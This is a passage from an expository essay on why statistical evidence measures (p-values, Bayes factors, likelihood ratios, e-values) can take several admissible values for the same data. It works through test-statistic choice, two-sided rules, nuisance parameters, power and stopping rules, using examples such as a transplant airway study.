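# Why measures of statistical evidence are not unique: p-values, Bayes factors, likelihood ratios and e-values

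## What a measure of statistical evidence is, and how one data set can yield several

A measure of statistical evidence is a number, computed from data, that expresses how strongly the data count against a hypothesis or favour one hypothesis over another. The oldest in common use is the p-value, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1900 and Ronald Fisher popularised from the 1920s. Harold Jeffreys proposed the Bayes factor in the 1930s. A smaller school, the likelihoodists, prefers the likelihood ratio. The newest is the e-value, which statisticians have studied in its own right only since about 2020. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) argue in *E-values as statistical evidence* that it belongs among these measures.

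With any of these measures, two statisticians can test the same hypothesis on the same data and get different numbers without either making a mistake. The likelihood ratio is an exception in one special case, which is the easiest place to begin.

### Seven of eight

Physicians tested the airways of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, a treatment that can bring lung complications. Each child inhaled methacholine, a drug that narrows the airways, and the physicians counted a child as over-reactive if a low concentration was enough to provoke a reaction. Two children were over-reactive before the transplant and eight afterwards. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, use the results as a worked example, and cross-tabulate the children like this:

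| | Over-reactive after | Not over-reactive after |
|---|---|---|
| **Over-reactive before** | 1 | 1 |
| **Not over-reactive before** | 7 | 12 |

Thirteen children did not change, so the simplest analysis leaves them out because they have no bearing on which direction change tends to take. Of the eight who changed, seven became over-reactive and one stopped being over-reactive.

Write θ for the chance that a child who changes moves in the majority direction, from normal airways to over-reactive ones. If change has no preferred direction, θ = 1/2. That is the null, the hypothesis under test. (Even overwhelming evidence against it would not show that the transplant was to blame, since the study had no comparison group of children who went without one. The numbers below concern θ and nothing further.)

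Treating the eight children as independent, the probability that exactly x of them become over-reactive is

C(8, x) × θˣ × (1 − θ)⁸⁻ˣ

where C(8, x) counts the ways of picking x children out of eight. Once θ has a value, this formula gives a probability for every possible result from zero to eight. A hypothesis that does this, fixing the probability of every possible outcome, is a simple hypothesis. Both "θ = 1/2" and "θ = 0.8" are simple. "θ is above 1/2" is a composite hypothesis, because it covers many probability distributions. It includes θ = 0.51, under which seven of eight has probability 0.035, and θ = 0.9, under which the same result has probability 0.38.

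The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a given parameter value, read as a function of that value. Here it is L(θ) = 8 × θ⁷ × (1 − θ). The likelihood ratio divides the likelihood under one simple hypothesis by the likelihood under another. For θ = 0.8 against θ = 0.5:

L(0.8) / L(0.5) = (8 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2) / (8 × 0.5⁸) = 256 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2 = 10.7

The 8 cancels, leaving 0.8⁷ × 0.2 / 0.5⁸. Seven of eight is therefore about 10.7 times as probable if θ is 0.8 as it is if θ is 0.5. The only choices were the model and the two hypotheses, so anyone who accepts those gets the same ratio.

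### Evidence, belief and action

The likelihood ratio of 10.7 does not mean the odds are more than ten to one that θ is 0.8, because those odds would be a statement of belief, which a likelihood ratio does not provide. The statistician Richard Royall, a leading likelihoodist, separates the questions of what to believe, how to act, and how to interpret the data as evidence.

Bayes' rule connects evidence to belief by multiplying a person's odds before seeing the data by the likelihood ratio to give their odds afterwards. A physician who began with even odds between 0.8 and 0.5 ends at 10.7 to 1 in favour of 0.8. A sceptical colleague who began at 20 to 1 for the null still favours it by almost two to one. The physicians still disagree about θ, but they agree that the data should multiply their odds in favour of 0.8 by 10.7. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2015), in *The philosophy of Bayes factors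 and the quantification of statistical evidence*, define evidence in this way, as the impact of data on the evaluation of a hypothesis.

Deciding how to act depends on the consequences as well as the evidence. A hospital might reasonably add a cheap breathing test after every transplant on much weaker evidence than this, but it would be unreasonable to withhold transplants even on much stronger evidence. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson built their theory of hypothesis testing around such decisions and how often they would be wrong in the long run. A strict follower of theirs would deny that a p-value measures evidence at all.

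Not everyone accepts Royall's division. Deborah Mayo is a philosopher in the error-probability tradition, which judges a result by how rarely the method would mislead. In *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), she allows that the division sounds sensible at first, but, as the title suggests, she goes on to object. Likelihoodists are impatient with talk of belief. The textbook chapter *Likelihoods* quotes Taper and Lele as saying "what we are interested in is what you can show".

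### When a hypothesis covers many values

Few researchers would have named θ = 0.8 in advance. The natural alternative is that θ is above 1/2, or merely different from it, and this hypothesis has no single likelihood to use as the numerator. One solution is to divide the highest likelihood under the alternative by the highest under the null, which gives the maximised likelihood ratio. Another is to average the likelihoods within each hypothesis.

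The Bayes factor averages. It requires a prior for each hypothesis, meaning a probability distribution over the parameter values within it, which the analyst fixes before seeing the data. The measure is then the ratio of the two prior-weighted average likelihoods:

BF = ∫ L(θ) π₁(θ) dθ / ∫ L(θ) π₀(θ) dθ

Here π₁ is the prior within the alternative (the hypothesis being compared with the null), and π₀ is the prior within the null. If each hypothesis contains just one value, there is nothing to average, so the Bayes factor equals the likelihood ratio.

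A p-value needs no alternative. The analyst picks a test statistic S, a function of the data that ranks outcomes by how badly they fit the null, and computes the probability, if the null is true, of an outcome that ranks at least as badly as the observed one:

p = P(S(X) ≥ S(x))

In this formula, x is the observed outcome and X is a random outcome under the null. If the null is composite, the analyst takes the largest value of this probability over all the distributions in the null. If S is the number of children who became over-reactive, the outcomes that count are S = 7 and S = 8, so p = (8 + 1)/256 = 0.035. More generally, statisticians call any statistic T a valid p-value if P(T ≤ α) ≤ α for every level α when the null is true.

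An e-value is the observed value of a non-negative statistic E whose expected value under the null is at most 1. Large values count against the null. An e-value can be pictured as the payoff from a one-dollar bet that, if the null is true, does no better than break even on average. A large payoff is therefore unlikely under the null. Markov's inequality gives the bound P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α, so a true null produces an e-value of 10 or more at most one time in ten.

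The 10.7 from the transplant data is also an e-value, because the likelihood ratio averages 1 under the null. That average is a sum over the nine possible results, and each result contributes its null probability times the ratio of its probability under θ = 0.8 to its null probability. The null probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the probabilities under θ = 0.8, which is 1.

The same 10.7 is therefore a likelihood ratio, a Bayes factor and an e-value, but these data allow other e-values too. A statistic that always equals 1 also meets the definition, though it is useless. Infinitely many others lie between that and the best possible bet, and whoever designs the bet chooses among them. The definition of a valid p-value, like that of an e-value, only states a condition, which many statistics meet. The Bayes factor has a formula, but the formula requires a choice of prior, so one data set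 can yield several Bayes factors as well as several p-values and e-values.

### What non-uniqueness is, and what it is not

A kind of evidence measure is non-unique when it has several admissible values for the same data and hypotheses. For example, Fagerland and colleagues ran five versions of the same standard test on the transplant data in the table above and got p-values from 0.034 to 0.077, on both sides of the customary 0.05 threshold.

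People often use the same name for two other problems. One is disagreement between different kinds of measure. Suppose a coin lands heads 115 times in 200 tosses. The two-sided p-value against a fair coin is 0.04, which many journals would accept as a finding that the coin is biased. A Bayes factor whose alternative has a uniform prior on θ from 0 to 1 is 1.2 in favour of the fair coin. Statisticians have argued over this conflict for decades, but it would persist even if every problem had only one p-value and one Bayes factor.

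The other is researchers' freedom in how they prepare and model data before they compute any measure. In the transplant study, the physicians set the cut-off for over-reactivity at a methacholine concentration of 8 milligrams per millilitre, and 12 of the 33 patients they enrolled did not complete the study. A different cut-off, or some way of allowing for the missing patients, could have changed the numbers in the table.

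*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) points out that just five such choices, each yes-or-no, make 32 possible analyses. To study the effect in practice, a large collaboration had at least five analysts independently reanalyse each of 100 claims, one from each of 100 published studies (*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). This freedom is in addition to non-uniqueness in the strict sense. Even when the cut-off, the patients and the model are fixed, so that everyone has the same table of 21 children, the data still yield the five p-values.

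### Different questions and different answers

Some analysis choices change the number because they change the question being asked. This may partly explain the best-known case of analysts reaching different results. In a 2018 project, 29 teams received the same data on football and were asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Their results differed widely, and many readers took this as bad news for social science. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the project and concluded that the main cause was an unclear research question. Del Giudice and Gangestad endorse the similar point that adding or dropping covariates, the background variables an analysis adjusts for, usually gives "different answers to different questions".

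The same thing happens with evidence measures, as a toy example from Morey and colleagues shows. Buttered toast falls 50 times and lands butter-side down 30 times. Here θ is the chance of landing butter-side down, and the prior favours values near one half. The Bayes factor is about 1.6 for "θ above 1/2" over "θ equal to 1/2", and 9.8 for "θ above 1/2" over "θ below 1/2". These results don't conflict, because they compare different pairs of hypotheses.

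Likewise, the transplant data give a likelihood ratio against θ = 0.5 of 2.9 for θ = 0.6, 10.7 for θ = 0.8 and 12.2 for θ = 0.9. These values differ because each is for a different alternative, and each comparison has one correct value. The five published p-values differ even though they are for the same children, null hypothesis and alternative.

The prior in a Bayes factor can be counted as either sort of choice. On one view, it is part of the hypothesis. Morey and colleagues lean toward this view, arguing that "θ > 1/2" has no definite empirical content until someone assigns weights to the values it covers, because without them it does not determine a probability for the data. Two analysts with different priors are then testing different hypotheses, and each has one correct Bayes factor. On the other view, "θ > 1/2" is already a complete hypothesis and the prior is a device for measuring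 the evidence about it, so two priors give two answers to the same question. Chugg and colleagues treat the prior this way when they list it among the things that make measures of evidence vary between analysts. How much non-uniqueness a Bayes factor has depends on which view is right, and calculation can't settle that.

Choices that leave the question unchanged are not all equally good either. For decisions about data, Del Giudice and Gangestad call a choice arbitrary only where there is reason to expect the alternatives to be equivalent. They want researchers to treat a better-justified choice as better, and they recommend open exploration when nobody can tell which is better. The same applies to evidence measures. An e-value that always equals 1 satisfies the definition but is useless, so its existence is no objection to the e-value of 10.7. Non-uniqueness is a serious problem only if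 several values remain after the obviously inferior ones are excluded.

In the transplant example, several admissible values remain, at least for p-values. Many people expect evidence to depend on the data and the hypotheses, not on who analyses them. A measure that doesn't meet this expectation might be a poor measure of evidence, or not one at all. Or the expectation might be too strict, since even the one undisputed number here, 10.7, requires naming θ = 0.8 as the alternative. Does having several admissible values disqualify a measure of evidence, and if so, which measures remain?

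## Choosing the test statistic for a p-value

### Why the null does not rank the outcomes

If θ = 1/2, the probabilities that 0, 1, 2, …, 8 of the eight children become over-reactive are 1, 8, 28, 56, 70, 56, 28, 8 and 1, each divided by 256. Before computing a p-value, the analyst has to decide which results fit the null at least as badly as the observed seven, and these probabilities do not determine that choice.

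An analyst who suspects that transplants harm the airways ranks results by the number of children who became over-reactive, which gives the earlier p-value of 0.035. An analyst open to change in either direction ranks results by their distance from four, so zero, one, seven and eight all count, and p = 18/256 = 0.070. An analyst who hopes that transplants calm the airways treats low numbers as the most extreme, so every result from zero to seven counts, and p = 0.996. All three p-values are valid if the analyst fixes the ranking before seeing the data.

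Ranking results by their probability under the null, with the least probable as the worst fit, depends on how finely the physicians describe what happened. Suppose they had listed the eight changes in order of transplant date. There are 256 possible sequences of better and worse, and under the null each has probability 1/256, so their probabilities cannot rank them. Some sequences would still look suspicious. A natural statistic here is the number of times the direction switches along the list, because few switches suggest that something about the ward changed over time. If the one child who improved came last, the list has a single switch. Sixteen of the 256 sequences have one switch or none, so p = 0.063. If that child came fourth, the list has two switches and p = 0.23, although seven of the eight children got worse in both cases.

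Gurevich and Vovk (2017), in *Test statistics and p-values*, treat an ordering of the outcomes as a basic ingredient of any p-value. In their account, this ordering comes from background information about the problem, not from the null hypothesis.

### Five p-values from almost the same ranking

The five published p-values for the transplant data differ mainly in how they turn the gap between the two counts, seven and one, into a probability. All five are two-sided and use this gap to measure misfit. Changing the ranking can also change a p-value, but it doesn't explain most of the differences here.

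The exact conditional version takes it as given that eight children changed. One tail has probability 9/256, and doubling it gives 0.070.

The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result. For seven of eight children, the upper tail is then 1/256 for eight plus 4/256 for seven, and doubling gives 10/256 = 0.039. The reason for the adjustment is that so few results are possible that the exact p-value jumps from 0.008 for eight of eight to 0.070 for seven of eight. The mid-p value for seven of eight is halfway between these two.

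The asymptotic version replaces the nine results with a smooth normal curve. Under the null, the gap between the counts has mean 0 and standard deviation √8, so

z = (7 − 1) / √8 = 2.12

and a normal curve has probability 0.034 beyond 2.12 in either direction. Some textbooks first subtract 1 from the gap, a "continuity correction" meant to bring the curve closer to the exact calculation. That gives z = 1.77 and p = 0.077.

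The exact unconditional version ranks every possible result for all 21 children by z, instead of taking the eight changers as given. With nine changers, the split must be at least eight to one for z to reach 2.12, which has probability 0.020 in one tail. With ten, it must be at least nine to one, which has probability 0.011. Eight changers gives the largest tail of any number up to 21, so averaging over the possible numbers of changers lowers the p-value. The weights in the average depend on the chance that a child changes at all. This chance is a nuisance parameter, meaning that it is unknown and isn't what the question is about. The method tries every value of it and keeps the highest p-value, 0.035.

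Only the two exact versions are guaranteed to be valid p-values. The mid-p is not valid when exactly eight children change, since it is then 0.039 or less for results of zero, one, seven and eight, which together have probability 0.070. In practice the number of changers varies, and the excess in some cases offsets the shortfall in others. Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each version would wrongly reject a true null at the 5% level in 9,595 scenarios, with between 10 and 100 pairs:

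| Version | p for the transplant data | Guarantee | Highest error rate found | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 0.034 | No | 5.4% | 42 |
| Asymptotic, continuity-corrected | 0.077 | No | 3.6% | 50 |
| Exact conditional | 0.070 | Yes | 3.7% | 49 |
| Mid-p | 0.039 | No | 5.0% | 43 |
| Exact unconditional | 0.035 | Yes | 5.0% | 43 |

(The last column is for a true difference of 25 percentage points. Power is the probability of rejecting the null when a particular alternative is true.)

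The mid-p version's error rate never went above 5%, although it isn't guaranteed to stay below that level. The asymptotic version's error rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though only slightly. The exact conditional version's error rate averaged about 2%, which is low enough that the test wastes data. Fagerland and colleagues advise against using it in any situation, and they also advise against the continuity correction. The versions can still give different p-values in larger samples. In a study of 161 myeloma patients, of whom 16 gained a complete response and 6 lost one, the asymptotic p-value is 0.033 and the exact conditional one is 0.053.

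If we follow that advice, only three of the five p-values for the transplant data remain, and their range is much narrower, from 0.034 to 0.039. Narrowing the range this way relies on judging a p-value by its average performance over all possible numbers of changers. Someone who thinks that only results with eight changers are relevant will keep 0.070. The dispute is about the reference set, the collection of possible outcomes over which the analyst computes the p-value. The reference set can also depend on other things, such as when the researchers would have stopped collecting data.

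### One hundred measurements

A constructed example shows real differences in ranking more clearly. A laboratory takes 100 independent measurements with an instrument whose errors are normally distributed with a known standard deviation of 1. The null hypothesis is that the true mean is zero. The measurements average 0.2, 56 of them are positive, and their squares add up to 104.

The first analyst uses the average. Under the null it has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, so 0.2 is two standard deviations from zero, and the two-sided p-value is 0.046.

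The second uses the sign test, which counts positive values. Under the null, each measurement is as likely to be positive as negative, so the p-value is the probability of getting at least 56 heads or at least 56 tails in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which is 0.27.

The third uses the sum of squares. Under the null, this sum has a chi-square distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 14. The chance of a sum of 104 or more is 0.37.

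All three calculations are correct, and because the standard deviation is known, they test the same simple null hypothesis. The p-values differ because each statistic responds to a different departure from the null. The average responds to a shift of the whole distribution. The sign count responds to an imbalance between positive and negative values, regardless of their size. The sum of squares grows when measurements lie farther from zero on either side. A shift of 0.2 adds only about 100 × 0.2² = 4 to it, which is small compared with its standard deviation of about 14. Other data would reverse the order. If the measurements averaged exactly zero and their squares added up to 140, the average would give p = 1 and the sum of squares p = 0.005, because the instrument would be noisier than assumed.

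The sum of squares is a strange choice for a question about the mean, and it's fair to discard it. The sign count is harder to dismiss because a large data-entry error affects it less. If a technician had typed in one measurement 10 units too high, the average would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 and its p-value would fall to 0.003, but the count of positive values would rise by at most one. An analyst who doesn't fully trust the data entry has a good reason, based on knowledge of the laboratory, to prefer the sign test.

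Even a test of a single mean can use more than one statistic. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) compares two p-values for a mean that are valid without assuming a normal distribution or any other particular shape. For a sample of four 2s and four 3s, the first is 0.00077 and the second is 0.00091. For a sample of zeros with two 5s, the first is 0.94 and the second is 0.50. The first is better when the evidence is spread over several large observations, and the second is better when it comes from only a few. Reporting the smaller of two p-values normally destroys validity, but the paper proves that the smaller one is itself a valid p-value in this problem, so an analyst can report it and do better than by using either test alone.

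### What "two-sided" means when the distribution is skewed

The null distribution in the transplant example is symmetric, so a result of one is as extreme as a result of seven. In a skewed distribution, a result has no obvious mirror image in the other tail, so the analyst needs a rule for how much of that tail to count.

Kulinskaya (2008), in *On two-sided p-values for non-symmetric distributions*, compares three rules for computing a two-sided p-value. The simplest doubles the one-sided p-value. Fisher recommended this in a 1946 letter because he thought departures in either direction deserve equal weight beforehand. Another adds up the probabilities of all outcomes, on both sides, that are no more probable than the observed one. The third, which Kulinskaya proposes, is the conditional p-value. It compares the observation only with outcomes on its own side of the centre, by dividing the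 one-sided p-value by the probability of landing on that side.

Two of Kulinskaya's examples illustrate how they perform. In the first, the null hypothesis is a 20% success rate, and five of ten trials succeed. In the second, six observations have a variance one tenth of the null value.

| Rule | Five successes in ten | Variance one-tenth of the null value |
|---|---|---|
| Double the smaller tail | 0.066 | 0.016 |
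| Add the outcomes no more probable | 0.033 | 0.107 |
| Conditional | 0.052 | 0.014 |

The rule that gives the smallest p-value in the first column gives by far the largest in the second. In the first example, no result in the lower tail is as improbable as five successes (even zero successes has probability 0.11), so the rule adds nothing to the upper-tail probability. In the second, the null distribution has a long right tail of low density. A tiny variance has a one-sided p-value of 0.008, but the rule adds 0.099 from large variances that are much less surprising. Kulinskaya concludes that a test built on this rule has so little power against small variances that it should not be called two-sided.

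Doubling can produce a "probability" above 1. The conditional rule avoids that and, unlike the rule based on improbability, always gives the same two-sided p-value to statistics that rank outcomes identically within each tail. But the analyst still has to choose the centre (the mean, the median or the mode) and, for discrete data, decide what to do when the centre is itself a possible outcome. In the transplant data the centre, four of eight, is a possible outcome, and the analyst must decide whether to include it in the upper side. If it counts in full, the conditional p-value is 9/163 = 0.055. Kulinskaya's modified version, which splits it, brings the p-value back to 0.070. Kulinskaya leaves the choice between the versions open.

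When Kulinskaya wrote, the binomial test used improbability in the statistical package R and doubling in another package, StatXact. A researcher with five successes in ten trials would have had a significant result at the 5% level in R but not in StatXact.

### Comparing two groups

There are even more options when the null contains a nuisance parameter. The standard case is a table with two groups and two possible results. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* (Choi, Blume and Dupont, 2015) uses an example in which one patient in ten succeeds on the first treatment and five in ten on the second. The null hypothesis that both treatments have the same success rate is composite, because that common rate could be anything.

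They list six p-values for this table:

| Method | p |
|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio test | 0.049 |
| Pearson's chi-square test | 0.051 |
| Fisher's exact test, one-sided | 0.070 |
| Mid-p | 0.076 |
| Fisher's exact test, two-sided | 0.141 |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | 0.143 |

Ronald Fisher's test removes the unknown rate by treating the total number of successes, six, as fixed. The common rate then cancels out of the probabilities. But only seven tables remain possible, with zero to six of the successes in the first group. The most extreme table has a two-sided p-value of 0.011 and the next, which is the observed table, has 0.141, so no p-value between them can occur.

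George Barnard's test fixes only the group sizes, which leaves 121 possible tables. For each value of the common rate, it adds up the probabilities of all tables that rank at least as badly as the observed one, and it reports the highest total. If the ranking is by Pearson's chi-square statistic, the total for this table is 0.052 when the common rate is 50%, and it peaks at about 0.062 when the rate is about 32%. Barnard's approach needs a ranking, and statisticians have used several. *A discussion on significance indices for contingency tables under small sample sizes* (Oliveira, Pereira and colleagues, 2018) ranks the tables by the maximised likelihood ratio. R. D. Boschloo's test ranks them by Fisher's p-value and then maximises over the common rate, as Barnard's does. In this example, Boschloo's ranking picks out the same tables as the chi-square statistic, so it also gives about 0.062,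 less than half the p-value from Fisher's own test.

Oliveira and colleagues propose eliminating the nuisance parameter, the common rate, by averaging over all its values with equal weight instead of taking the maximum. This is close to putting a prior on the common rate, and it controls the error rate on average over the possible common rates, not at each one. In their comparison, Fisher's test had the least power, followed in increasing order by Barnard's test, the chi-square test, their averaged test and the asymptotic likelihood ratio test.

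### Does power pick out the best p-value?

One could reply that some test statistics are better than others. Lehmann (1992), in *Introduction to Neyman and Pearson (1933)*, recalls that nineteenth-century testers chose their statistics on intuitive grounds, but testers no longer have to. The econometrician Aris Spanos (2024) argues in *On Frequentist Testing* that good choices of test statistic can be distinguished from bad ones by their error probabilities.

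Choosing the most powerful test works very well for the 100 measurements. If the true mean is 0.2 and the analyst tests at the 5% level, the average has power of about 52%, the sign count 30% and the sum of squares 9%. As long as the normal model holds, this is a reason to prefer the average's p-value of 0.046 to the 0.27 and 0.37 from the other two statistics.

The reply rests on the lemma that Neyman and Pearson (1933) made the foundation of their approach in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. When the null and the alternative are both simple, the most powerful test with a given error rate under the null rejects when the likelihood ratio of the alternative to the null exceeds some threshold. The best ranking of the outcomes is therefore by likelihood ratio.

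Mackey, Park and Fong (2015), in *STATS 300A Lecture 12*, illustrate the lemma with a patient's first symptom. The null is that the patient has a cold and the alternative is flu:

| | Sneezing | Fever | Fainting | Sore throat | Runny nose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if cold | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Probability if flu | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.47 |

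Fever and fainting are equally improbable for a cold, so the null hypothesis alone can't rank one above the other. Flu makes fever ten times as likely and fainting only twice as likely, so the likelihood ratio ranks fever first. If we rank symptoms by their improbability under a cold, a sore throat has a p-value of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.05. If we rank them by likelihood ratio, sneezing also comes ahead of a sore throat, because a sore throat is nearly as rare with flu as with a cold, and the p-value rises to 0.30.

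So the lemma does settle the ranking, by bringing in an alternative. The trouble is that most alternatives are composite, and each value within them has its own best ranking. Sometimes these all agree. For the transplant data, the likelihood ratio of any θ against 1/2, when x of the eight children become over-reactive, is

(2θ)ˣ × (2 − 2θ)⁸⁻ˣ

For every θ above 1/2, the likelihood ratio against θ = 1/2 rises with x, so the best ranking of outcomes is the same whichever of these values is true. The test based on this ranking is uniformly most powerful, meaning that no other test with the same error rate has more power at any value in the alternative. An analyst who asks only whether transplants make airways worse therefore has one best ranking, which gives p = 0.035. The analyst could still count the observed result at half weight and report a mid-p of 0.020.

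For θ below 1/2, the ratio falls as x rises, so the best ranking is the reverse. If the alternative is "θ differs from 1/2", no ranking can be best on both sides, so no uniformly most powerful test exists. Mackey and colleagues give the same argument for a normal mean. In the laboratory example, a 5% test that rejects only for high averages has 64% power if the mean is 0.2 and almost none if it is −0.2. The usual two-sided test has 52% power at both means, so neither test is more powerful in both cases.

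Theorists get around this by considering only unbiased tests, those whose power never falls below their error rate. This rules out the one-sided test, and there is often a uniformly most powerful test among those that remain. For a normal mean it is the usual two-sided test. For the transplant data, the best unbiased 5% test always rejects at zero or eight, which together have probability 2/256 under the null hypothesis. To bring its error rate up to 5%, it also rejects at one or seven, but only 67.5% of the time. The observed result was seven, so the optimal procedure, which practically no one follows, is to draw a random number, and two hospitals with identical data could reach opposite conclusions.

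In the variance example, the best unbiased 5% test puts 3.7% in the lower tail and 1.3% in the upper tail. Kulinskaya shows that the best split changes with the level, so any p-value based on one fixed rule generally gives up some unbiasedness. One can also reasonably reject the preference for unbiasedness. A physician who cares much more about missing harm than about missing benefit might well want a test with low power in one direction.

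### Departures of every kind

The problem is worse when the alternative is only that the null distribution is wrong in some way, as in goodness-of-fit tests. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that these tests cannot work against every alternative, which is supposed to be their attraction.

Think of each separate kind of departure from the null (a shift, a change in spread, a lean to one side, a ripple, a finer ripple and so on) as a direction. There are infinitely many directions that are mathematically independent of each other. For any test with error rate α, take the largest amount by which its power differs from α in each direction, for departures up to size K. Janssen shows that

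sum of (largest difference in each direction)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1)

The right-hand side is the same for every test, and it doesn't depend on the sample size if the departures are suitably scaled. If α is 5% and K is 2, the size of a shift of 0.2 in the 100 measurements, the right-hand side is about 2.5. Each direction in which a test has more than 35% power adds more than 0.3² = 0.09 to the left-hand side, so there can be at most 28 such directions. A one-sided test aimed at any single direction would have 64% power in that direction. Any test has power hardly above its error rate in all but a finite number of directions.

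So a test meant to detect any departure from the null hypothesis is effective against only a limited set of departures, which its user may never have examined. The popular Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions, and Janssen reports that it is mostly sensitive to deviations of the median. Janssen advises statisticians to find out which departures the tests in their software detect best, and then choose a test based on the departures that matter in their experiment.

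There may be no best test even for the departures that come up in practice. *A new set of tools for goodness-of-fit validation* (2022) simulates the power of a new test and two established ones, Anderson–Darling and Berk–Jones, against nine alternatives chosen to cover a range of shapes, and finds that none of the three is the most powerful against all nine.

"More powerful" has several meanings when samples are large, depending on whether the error rate stays fixed or shrinks as the data accumulate. Janssen compares the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with tests whose target directions are chosen from the data. When the error rate is fixed and departures from the null hypothesis get ever smaller, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is superior in most directions. When the error rate shrinks, the data-driven tests reach optimal power in infinitely many directions, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does so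 only in a special case. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is fully efficient under a third criterion, in which the departure stays fixed.

I think the power reply is therefore right about bad statistics and wrong about uniqueness.

 

It rules out the sum of squares and settles one-sided questions about a single parameter. Beyond that, analysts have to choose which departures from the null hypothesis matter, and they can reasonably choose different ones. *Multiple testing* (2026) notes as a routine point that the alternative hypothesis may influence which statistic to use.

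### Divergence and decision p-values

The power argument also assumes that a p-value is meant to help someone reject or accept hypotheses with few errors in the long run. The epidemiologist and statistician Sander Greenland disputes this in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values* (2023), arguing that the term "p-value" refers to two different things.

A decision p-value is the smallest error rate at which the chosen test would reject the null. Its quality depends on how the test performs over many samples, so power is the natural criterion. A divergence p-value starts from a measure of the distance between the observed data and the closest prediction of the hypothesis, and gives the position of that distance in the distribution expected if the hypothesis were true. It needs no alternative hypothesis, and Greenland treats it as a measure of how compatible the data are with the hypothesis.

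The two usually give the same number for a hypothesis such as "the mean is exactly zero". Gelman (2023), in *4 different meanings of p-value*, finds that the four meanings coincide when the data and the statistic are continuous and the null is a single point. They differ for a hypothesis that covers an interval. Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether the mean lies between −0.1 and 0.1, because an error that small wouldn't matter. The observed average of 0.2 is one standard deviation from the upper end of the interval and three from the lower end. The two-sided p-value is 0.317 for the upper end and 0.003 for the lower end.

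The divergence p-value is the larger of the two, 0.317, because the upper end is the part of the hypothesis closest to the data. The decision p-value from the uniformly most powerful unbiased test is their average, 0.160. Greenland shows that in problems like this, the divergence p-value is at most twice the decision p-value. Replacing the decision p-value with the divergence p-value in a 5% test could cut its power from 80% to 71%, which matters to someone running many tests. Greenland argues that for describing one data set, the difference is no more than the information from one coin toss.

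The divergence p-value has less power, but it behaves sensibly as the hypothesis changes. It is 1 whenever the observed average lies inside the interval, whereas the decision p-value can be far lower. For a single measurement exactly on the edge of an interval from −1 to 1, the decision p-value is 0.52. Mark Schervish showed in 1996 that decision p-values can also make a narrow hypothesis look better supported than a broader one that contains it.

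Greenland's distinction rebuts the claim that p-values can't measure evidence because optimal tests behave oddly, since the oddities come from the pursuit of power. It does not make the p-value unique, and Greenland acknowledges that there may be many choices of discrepancy measure. For example, the squared distance of the 100 measurements from zero is 104, which is the sum of 100 for their scatter around their own average and 4 for the distance of that average from zero. Both 104 and 4 are divergences in Greenland's sense. The 104 measures how far the data are from the null with nothing else assumed, and gives p = 0.37. The 4 measures how far the null is from the best-fitting normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and gives p = 0.046. An analyst who trusts the normal model will report p = 0.046, while one who wants to check the whole model at once will report p = 0.37.

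## Choosing the set of outcomes that could have occurred

A p-value is a sum of probabilities, mostly of outcomes that did not happen, so the analyst has to know which outcomes were possible. In the transplant study, the possible outcomes depend on what would have made the physicians stop. The p-value of 0.035 is based on the assumption that they planned to observe exactly eight children who changed.

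Suppose they had planned instead to continue until one child stopped being over-reactive, and that this child was the eighth to change. The number of children who changed could then have been any positive whole number. A total of eight or more requires that the first seven children to change all became over-reactive. Under the null this has probability (1/2)⁷ = 1/128, so p = 0.008.

We can just as easily imagine that the physicians planned to stop at the seventh child to become over-reactive, or to test the null after every change and stop as soon as the one-sided p-value fell below 0.05. The second plan could have ended the study at the fifth change (five out of five) or the eighth (seven out of eight), but not at the sixth or seventh.

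| Plan | Results at least as bad for the null | p | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test after each change, stop below 0.05 | Stopping by the eighth change | 13/256 = 0.051 | 5θ⁷(1 − θ) |
| Observe eight changers | Seven or eight over-reactive | 9/256 = 0.035 | 8θ⁷(1 − θ) |
| Stop at the seventh to become over-reactive | Eight changers or fewer | 9/256 = 0.035 | 7θ⁷(1 − θ) |
| Stop at the first to improve | Eight changers or more | 1/128 = 0.008 | θ⁷(1 − θ) |

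The constant in front of each likelihood is the number of orders in which seven changes one way and one the other could have occurred under that plan. If the physicians stop at the first child to improve, that child must come last, so there is only one order. This constant cancels in the ratio, as before, so the likelihood ratio for θ = 0.8 against θ = 0.5 is 10.7 under all four plans.

The example takes its form from *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* (Lindley and Phillips, 1976). In the usual textbook version, which appears in *The likelihood principle*, a coin gives nine heads and three tails. The p-value is 0.073 if the plan was to toss the coin 12 times and 0.033 if the plan was to toss it until the third tail.

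### The likelihood principle and Birnbaum's theorem

According to the likelihood principle, two results whose likelihood functions differ only by a constant factor carry the same evidence about θ. The four plans therefore make no difference to the evidence, and a measure that gives 0.035 for one and 0.008 for another is responding to something else. (The principle doesn't specify how to measure the evidence. Likelihoodists add the law of likelihood, which makes the likelihood ratio the measure.)

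In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two others that seem reasonable. Under the conditionality principle, if a coin toss decides which of two experiments researchers run, the evidence depends only on the experiment they ran. The sufficiency principle lets analysts ignore any detail of the data whose probability, given the rest, is the same for every value of the parameter θ.

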